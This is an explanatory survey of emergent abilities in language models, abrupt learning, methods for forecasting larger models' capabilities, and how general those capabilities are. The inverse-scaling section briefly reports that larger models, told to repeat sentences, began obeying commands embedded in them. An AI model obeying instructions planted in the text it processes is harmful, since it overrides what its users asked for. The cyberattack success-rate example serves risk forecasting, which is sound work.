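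Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed almost completely, with few in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

Training only one model of each size can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size could easily see three failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill requires the fourth size. With other random seeds, the skill might appear at the second size or the fifth. On a related task, counting, Zhao and colleagues could get either a nearly straight line or a sharp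 jump by choosing which seed to plot.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This is a continuous version of exact match, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The results still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

One change was abrupt across the full set of runs. Models with one layer never learned to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, however wide the models were, although they were perfect at the trained lengths. At three layers, some models suddenly did this very well. The researchers interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a study that trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

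To test larger models without repeating their pretraining, Zhao and colleagues took two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the parameters of each version's last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the training data, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above 25%. The split also appeared in the loss on the right answers, but not in the general loss on text.

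A score near zero on a four-option test is worse than guessing and meant that the model gave no valid answer. The experiment therefore measured whether models relearned the answer format more than it measured knowledge or reasoning. An experiment on grammar comes closer to showing a real difference in ability. Small Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both of two rules, only one of which is correct in English. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule to new sentences every time, but some applied the wrong one every time.

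All of these models are tiny compared with GPT-3. Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so no one knows how often a frontier model misses or gains an ability by chance. Larger models succeeded more reliably in most of the experiments, which suggests that luck matters less for a given skill as models grow. Luck could still matter for skills at the limit of what the largest models can learn.

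### Abrupt learning inside the network

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes in a network when an ability appears. The researchers studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence: after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the next token should be 9.

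The probability that a model gave to the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing depended on the random seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

At the same moment as the jump, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly over the text to concentrating it on a few useful positions, such as the previous token or the token to copy, much as induction heads do. Baherwani and colleagues call such patterns sparse because most of the attention weights are close to zero.

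To find out whether the new patterns caused the improvement, they transplanted them:

1. They ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded each head's attention weights.
2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before the jump and made one head at a time use the later weights.
3. They picked the 16 heads whose replacement raised the probability of the right token most, and replaced their weights together.

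This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed and mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right tokens. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, although choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt may exaggerate the effect. Baherwani and colleagues got similar results with other simple tasks, including identifying which person in a sentence was receiving something.

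An artificial task shows why such patterns might be hard to learn gradually. The model sees 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the model has to discover which three. There are 560 possible sets of three. Attending to only two of the right bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the result when it is 1. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped in a step each time the model found one of the sets. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 bits, models learned only the simplest patterns within 10,000 training steps.

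The jumps in this task appeared in the loss itself, so a misleading metric cannot have caused them. The Pythia results are slightly more open to that objection because probability, though continuous, is a nonlinear function of the loss. If the loss fell steadily from 8 to 0, the probability would stay below 2% for the first half of the fall. A rise between two neighbouring checkpoints is still very fast, because the later checkpoints are only 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000.

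Abrupt learning of this kind is compatible with smooth scaling laws. Baherwani and colleagues support the hypothesis that a model learns many separate skills, each quite suddenly and at a different time, and that the average over these skills is a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues had also thought this idea worth studying.

The models in these experiments all have fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks are elementary, as the researchers acknowledge, so the results may not extend to abilities such as advanced mathematics. The results also concern jumps during the training of a single model. Larger models learned a task earlier on average, but a sudden jump during training does not imply an equally sharp threshold in model size.

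### Which claims about sharpness survive

A jump in exact-match accuracy, measured on a handful of models, is no longer good evidence that anything abrupt happened inside them. This weakens the case for much of the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, including three-digit addition. The program-writing result also uses a pass-or-fail score, and a rise from 6% to 13% when model size doubles is not very dramatic anyway. The MMLU results are harder to dismiss, because Du and colleagues found a threshold on the same test with a continuous metric.

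The claim that large models can do things small ones cannot is better supported, provided it refers to useful performance. A model that adds two numbers correctly once in several hundred attempts is better than chance but still useless as a calculator. Size only roughly predicts when an ability will appear, because data, training time and luck can all change the size required.

There is good evidence that individual small networks learn some skills abruptly, but whether large models gain complex abilities this way is unknown. *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested in October 2026. The strict definition of emergence requires a change inside the network, and the attention experiments come closer to showing one than any test score does. But an attention head learning which positions to attend to falls far short of a new, simpler description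 of the whole model.

The dispute over sudden jumps leaves open whether developers can predict an ability. Researchers can sometimes predict a sharp rise if they know the underlying curve, and people who never thought to test for an ability can be surprised by it even if it improved gradually.

### Why pass-or-fail scores can matter for harm

Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear as abruptly as arithmetic did, and that developers would struggle to anticipate them. The mirage argument removes this worry only if the harm itself grows smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the best metric depends on what people care about, and for some dangers people care about whether an attempt succeeds or fails.

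If a cyberattack requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that completes each step with probability 0.8 succeeds 11% of the time. The success rate rises to 60% at 0.95 per step and 90% at 0.99. A researcher who tracks single steps would see modest progress, while the owner of the target computer would see break-ins go from occasional to routine. The steep curve is a property of the attack itself, since completing nine of the ten steps may achieve nothing.

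The right measure depends on how the model is used. An attacker who can try again 20 times has a 90% chance of at least one success even at a success rate of 0.8 per step, if the attempts are independent. A human expert who can repair one faulty step would also benefit from a model that usually fails on its own. In such cases the model becomes dangerous earlier than a pass-or-fail test of single attempts would suggest. Developers therefore have reason to measure individual steps for early warning, because progress is visible there sooner, and to test whole attempts, with realistic retries and human help, to judge how dangerous the model already is.

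## Forecasting what a larger model will be able to do

Before a training run, a developer can use a scaling law to forecast the finished model's loss. But a safety team needs to know about specific abilities, such as whether the model will be able to break into a computer system. The team therefore has to use the training plan and tests of smaller models to predict which tasks the model will do and how often it will succeed.

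Most of the research is about benchmark scores. Researchers can run a benchmark on smaller models, extrapolate from the scores and compare the forecast with the larger model's result. They cannot use this approach to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test, because there are no scores to extrapolate. Real-world effects are even harder to forecast because they depend on people as well as the model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives two examples: how many working hours a software company will save with an AI assistant, and how dependent a user will become on a chatbot.

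### From loss to a test score

One common method fits two curves, from compute to loss and from loss to the test score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The share of wrong answers, averaged over many tests, followed this formula, in which ε, k and γ are positive constants fitted to the results:

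error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, using smaller models trained with a twentieth of its compute. Forecasting its loss took about 1/300 of its compute. The average covered 17 of 46 tests, chosen because a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance on them. Single tests were harder to predict, probably because forecasting errors on different tests partly cancel in an average.

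Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and related accuracy directly to compute, C:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

This produces an S-shaped curve. If a model scores 25% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute would raise the score to 42% and a hundred times would raise it to 58%. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. On 12 benchmarks, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute were off by 2 points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The direct method did better than the two-curve method, and they attribute this to errors adding up across the two-curve method's stages. But when fitting the curve, they still had to exclude models that scored within 5 points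 of chance.

Such curves become unreliable when extrapolated further. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to forecast how often the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia would solve problems in one benchmark. The forecasts were useful only when they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute.

### Equal loss and equal ability

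The two-curve method assumes that models with the same loss have similar abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. When two models had the same pretraining data and similar loss on ordinary text, they also had similar loss on the right answers to test questions. This held even between Transformers and Mamba, a very different architecture. Model size and tokenizer made little difference, but changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relationship between the two losses.

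Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and rely on it to compare model designs in small experiments. However, the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues concerns loss on the right answers, which can fall without raising accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on a set of science questions, although its loss on the right answers followed the fitted curve. The correspondence also has exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on other tasks.

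### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast that extrapolated much further in compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and its results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000. The formula for HumanEval has the same form as that of Krajewski and colleagues, but it averages the logarithm of the pass rate across problems. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed.

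OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

The forecast covered only problems that every model used in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. If a small model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, researchers can measure its pass rate and extrapolate. The result is therefore good evidence that developers can forecast how a weak ability will grow, but it provides no evidence about abilities that the smaller models lacked completely. The forecast did not include the hardest problems, where such abilities were most likely.

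### Learning from other developers' models

Training a series of models just to make a forecast is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that already existed:

1. They collected the scores of 77 public base models, from 21 families, on standard benchmarks.
2. They summarised each model's scores in three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%. The others mainly reflected reasoning and programming.
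3. Within a family, these numbers rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Some families gained more from the same compute than others.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the three numbers to the score on a new task.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations and tested it on 30 larger ones. The curve accurately forecast scores on tasks that researchers had listed as emergent abilities, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts from compute alone were much less accurate. In May 2024, they also published forecasts for models that did not yet exist, and those forecasts held up when checked against 20 new models that September.

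They also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, using a curve fitted to weaker models. They placed GPT-4 on the curve using its own scores on simpler benchmarks, so the method can save developers from running a difficult test once a model exists. To make the prediction before training, a developer would first have to estimate the three numbers from the planned compute, which requires a known trend for that family of models.

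### Irregular trends and inverse scaling

Scores do not always follow a trend that researchers can extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tests in the data from Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, varied too much, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

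Some of the remaining 61% may still be predictable, because Lourie, Hu and Cho counted sudden S-shaped improvements as irregular, and some other methods can fit such curves. Krajewski and colleagues also used popular benchmarks and left out scores near chance, which helps explain their better results.

Even for a single test, the trend can depend on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in another group's data. The two experiments differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On one question-answering test, switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code reversed which of two pretraining datasets seemed better. A developer therefore can't assume that a trend found by another group will hold for its own models.

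Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest to find examples, using models trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 operations. In one winning task, the model must complete a quote that starts with "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", choosing between "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder", the familiar ending, even though the instruction ruled it out. On this task, GPT-4 did worse than guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model.

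McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Redefine π as 462 and give its first digit | Answering 3 |
| The model imitates human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answering no |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle not a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | Answering dog |
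| Examples in the prompt are misleading | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won | Judging by whether the bet won |

The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. Since people were deliberately looking for failures, the results do not indicate how common inverse scaling is. Some of the trends also reversed. On the question about John's pet and others like it, small models were right nearly every time and larger ones almost never, but GPT-4 was nearly perfect. (The right answer was always "yes", so the small models may simply have preferred that word.)

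An improving trend can also reverse. In another task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. They improved up to about 10^21 operations and then got worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to obey the commands. A forecast based on the smaller models would have predicted further improvement.

### Forecasting from models that fail

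When every available model scores at chance, the scores contain no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes improvement begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it begin earlier still. They used this to forecast when ordinary few-shot prompts would start to work:

1. They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at about chance level with a few-shot prompt.
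2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of data for the task.
3. For each amount, D, they estimated the pretraining loss, E, below which scores began to rise. They fitted the formula E = k × (ln D)^a + c, in which k, a and c are constants.
4. They reduced D to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. The formula then gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

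They checked the forecasts with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual threshold. That tolerance is fairly loose, because by the 2022 scaling formula, a model trained with 10^22 operations would need about five times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. Many of the actual errors were much smaller, however.

The method could forecast the threshold on MMLU using models with 4.3 times less compute than was needed to reach it. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these ranges are far short of the thousandfold range in OpenAI's forecast, and that people may need more warning of dangerous abilities.

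Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for trends hidden by flat overall scores. They tested 56 models and grouped the questions by how difficult they were for the smaller models. As models grew, results on hard questions first got worse and then better. Results on easy questions improved, worsened and then improved again. The early changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving.

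One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to the opposite direction, which is the right answer to the question without "doesn't", another easier task that resembles the real one.

To make a forecast, Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, extended both, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this predicted a rise that a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they identified the threshold by eye, using scores from models on both sides of it, and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the patterns. A developer with only the smaller models would not have this information, so the test was easier than a real forecast. The method has also only been shown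 to work on multiple-choice questions.

### Hinted scaling laws

Another approach is to make a test easier until weak models can pass some of it. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published this method in November 2026. Their main example uses GSM8K and Delphi, a series of open-weight models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Delphi models below 10^22 operations solve only 0.5–2% of the problems without help. The method has four steps:

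1. Choose a type of hint whose strength, H, can vary. The researchers can show the model the first part of a worked solution, or show the whole solution with some words hidden. They can also let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token, by adding H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the model's own. At H = 0, the test is the original one.
2. Measure the accuracy of each small model at many hint levels.
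3. Fit one formula to all the results, where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve:

   accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

F is the score of models that cannot yet do the task, B and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve, and the three β values are fitted constants. Putting the larger model's compute into the formula and setting H to 0 gives its forecast score without hints.

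The formula treats hints and compute as interchangeable at a fixed rate. Suppose ten times the compute adds 2 to the sum inside the brackets, and one unit of hint adds 4. A unit of hint then has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute, so testing a small model with hints helps predict how a much larger one will do without them. In the experiments, the rate at which hints substituted for compute was roughly constant.

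The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 operations, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The hinted law, fitted only to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, forecast this score to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and one fitted to models trained with up to 10^22 operations was still 12 points too low. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests: GSM8K, AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions).

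The Delphi forecast used a teacher and several training runs at most of the smaller sizes. With only the original run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Without a teacher, hints from partly hidden solutions gave forecasts that were much too low over long extrapolations, while hints from the start of the solution gave forecasts that were much too high. Averaging the two forecasts worked better, though their errors may not always cancel. The main results also leave out cases where no model in a family solved any problems, so they do not test how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

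All the hints in these experiments required an existing solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues used worked solutions, and their teacher for Delphi was a stronger model with the solution in its prompt. A teacher must also use the same tokens as the model under test. The method cannot help with problems that nobody can solve or abilities that nobody has written a test for. For agents, the researchers suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tried this or applied the method to safety tests.

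### Gains after the forecast

A forecast applies to a model used in a particular way, often a base model with a few-shot prompt. Later changes, such as post-training, can make the same model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In 2023, OpenAI found that post-training made little difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training has since come to have a much larger effect, especially in reasoning models, so a forecast based only on pretraining loss would miss much of what they can do.

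Users can add abilities too. Snell and colleagues show that fine-tuning can take a model from chance level to useful performance on a task, and anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model. Tools can make up for a weakness that the forecast correctly predicted, such as poor arithmetic.

Some of these gains are predictable. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to forecast how much stronger ones would benefit from chain-of-thought prompts, and found that the benefit grew with ability. Krajewski and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem would succeed, and found that extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. A safety team can therefore forecast performance with the best known prompts and many attempts, not just with a single plain prompt. But the team cannot account for techniques not yet invented,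 so a forecast that is accurate for current techniques may later turn out too low.

Post-training can also make a model worse at some tasks. McKenzie and colleagues asked models to repeat sentences exactly, including spelling mistakes. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistakes, and this tendency was stronger in some models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

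## How general the capabilities are

Developers offer the same model for programming, law, medicine and much else. When researchers call such a model general, they can mean that it does a wide range of tasks (breadth), that training on one thing makes it better at another (transfer), or that it can finish long tasks without help (autonomy).

A system can have one of these without the others. A program that passes each request to one of a hundred separately trained networks has breadth without transfer. The protein model ESM has transfer without much breadth, because its pretraining helps with many tasks, all of them about proteins. DeepMind's AlphaGo played whole games of the board game Go by itself, better than any person, but could do nothing else. GPT-3 could attempt almost any task that fitted into a prompt, but the software tasks it could complete take a person only a few seconds.

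### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that rank high on a mathematics test also tend to rank high on a programming test, which would be unlikely if the two abilities were separate. Epoch AI compared model rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

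Principal component analysis summarises such correlations by finding the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to 96 recent model configurations (the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts twice) and twelve benchmarks, and found that one component accounted for 79% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and notes that the figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40–60%. With a related method, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Even for creativity, *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six areas.

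These percentages largely restate the correlations. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With Zhu's twelve benchmarks and average correlation of 0.79, the formula gives 81%.

A common factor in benchmark scores can arise without a common underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all, so each new model is better at all of them.

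A simple model shows how the contingent world could produce the observed correlations. Suppose each score is the sum of general progress up to the model's release date, T, and a skill specific to that benchmark, S. If the specific skills are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between any two benchmarks is:

r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(S))

When T varies four times as much as S, the correlation r is 0.8, about what Zhu measured. Among models released on the same day, T would be constant and r would be zero.

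Zhu therefore removed the trend over time from every score. This reduced the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain because there are so few models, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

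So date and size explain part of the common factor, but apparently not all of it. The rest could come from a shared ability, or from money, since a company that can afford good training data for programming can usually afford it for mathematics too.

### What the common factor leaves out

In Epoch AI's larger and more varied collection of benchmarks, the first component captured only about half the variation. The second was borderline significant, and models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the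 contingent world.

Newer models show a similar split. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra's successor came first overall on a set of 206 professional tasks but was still weak at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is modest, though, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

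Krakauer thinks specialisation is growing. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group had only four models. Zhu's figure of 79%, from a much larger group in July 2026, is not evidence of a lasting collapse, although it came from different benchmarks.

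Zhu also tested how useful the leftover variation is for prediction, by predicting a model's score on one of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. A buyer can therefore get most, but not all, of the information in a model's benchmark scores from a single number.

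### One general model in 2020, 2023 and 2026

Correlations describe how models compare with each other but don't measure how good any of them is, so the table shows what the leading general models of three periods could do. GPT-4's exam and word-problem scores come from OpenAI's technical report on the model.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Leading models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 44% | 86% | above 90% |
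| Mathematics | 80% of three-digit additions | 92% of grade-school word problems | Proofs of famous open problems |
| Software tasks, by the time a person needs | 9 seconds | about 5 minutes | at least 16 hours |
| Paid freelance projects | – | – | 41% |

On Krakauer's scale of general ability, which is based on five benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 14, GPT-4 scores 58 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scores 100. All five benchmarks are now too easy or nearly too easy, so the 2026 column relies on harder tasks.

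The software row gives METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). The figures for long tasks are less certain than those for short ones because, as of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

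Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians gave Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve 67 problems from several fields of mathematics in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. One of the mathematicians thought an expert in the right field could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, so the range of problems was more remarkable than any single result.

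The results of late 2026 are much stronger. In September, an OpenAI model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. Scientific American reports that OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. A Lean-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, followed by November, and its written version is 1,147 pages long (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). In August, a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but improved a bound on a related problem in the process (Anthropic, 2026, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*).

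The Remote Labor Index tests both the breadth and the autonomy of AI agents. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. People decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work by comparing it with the professional's, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

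This is the best evidence that a single model can do many kinds of long tasks, but it also means Fable 5.2 still failed on most projects.

### Pretraining, post-training and tools

Early gains came mainly from pretraining. Since 2024, post-training has mattered much more, as o3's lead over GPT-4o showed. Krakauer's measure of general ability began rising faster in mid-2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

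An agent also needs a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* defines as the code around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and tracks its progress. Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better harnesses. In the July 2026 round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, which opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. With this harness, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Fable 5 on 16.1%, all above the previous record of 4.17%. Since all three used the same harness, the large differences between them must come from the models or their budgets. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and the others $50.

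The causes depend on each other, so we can't assign an exact percentage to each. A harness is of little use to a model that cannot judge whether a file matches a brief, and reinforcement learning can only reward good answers if the model sometimes produces them. Still, the record suggests a rough division. Pretraining on varied text had already given GPT-3 its breadth, and the ability to work autonomously for hours came later, with post-training and tools.

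### Images, robots, proteins and molecules

To apply pretraining beyond language, some developers pretrain a separate model on another kind of data. Others extend a general model until it can do the same tasks as a specialized one.

CLIP could recognise objects in ImageNet pictures about as accurately as a standard network trained on the dataset's 1.28 million labelled pictures, even though CLIP had not been trained on them. Current general models take pictures as input alongside text. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, while earlier Claude models had needed a complicated harness to play Pokémon.

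General models are also improving at robotics. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test in simulated environments, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Simulators leave out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn parts and unexpected objects, so this improvement only begins to address Malik's objection that flexible intelligence requires acting in the physical world.

General models now attempt biology work once done by specialised systems such as AlphaFold. OpenAI had a laboratory test 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2, and 35 of them (11%) bound to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). Such a result is better evidence than a benchmark score because it shows directly whether the proteins bind.

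Chemistry provides a warning about copying the recipe. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of symbols, so a model can learn to fill in hidden atoms much as BERT filled in hidden words. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, pretrained such models with between 60,000 and 204 million parameters on up to 42.4 billion tokens. They then tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. The pretraining loss fell whenever they increased model size, data or training time, but the effect on the tasks depended on which of these they increased:

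| What increased | Pretraining loss | Performance on the 36 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Fell | Usually improved |
| Data | Fell | Improved up to about 2.7 billion tokens, then stalled or got worse |
| Training time | Fell | Levelled off early after fine-tuning; often got worse when the pretrained network stayed fixed |

In the experiment on training time, the best results came before the model had finished its first pass through the data. When Sagawa and Kojima kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple layer on top, performance on 26 of the 36 tasks tended to fall as the loss improved.

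Increasing model size was the only change in the study that mostly helped, so larger chemical models may still be useful. The experiments on data and training time used a model with only 4.9 million parameters. By the end of the longest run, it had processed about 35,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann's rule recommends, so a larger model might have made better use of the extra data. Even the largest model in the study was about 1/860 the size of GPT-3.

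A deeper reason the recipe transfers less well here may be that web text includes examples of many tasks people later want done, whereas a list of molecules does not show which ones act against HIV. A model can therefore become very good at the notation without learning much about the property a chemist cares about. If so, lower pretraining loss helps most when the pretraining data contain something like the later task.

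### The sceptical case

Sceptics point to uneven abilities, to test questions in the training data and to weak transfer beyond well-covered subjects. The AI researcher François Chollet linked the last two in a 2019 argument that Krakauer summarises. He argued that a benchmark measures skill, and that a developer can produce that skill with enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason.

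Training data do overlap with tests. OpenAI put part of the training set for its grade-school word problems into GPT-4's pretraining data, which makes the 92% in the table less impressive. But contamination seems to affect estimates of progress more than comparisons between models. Zhu cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

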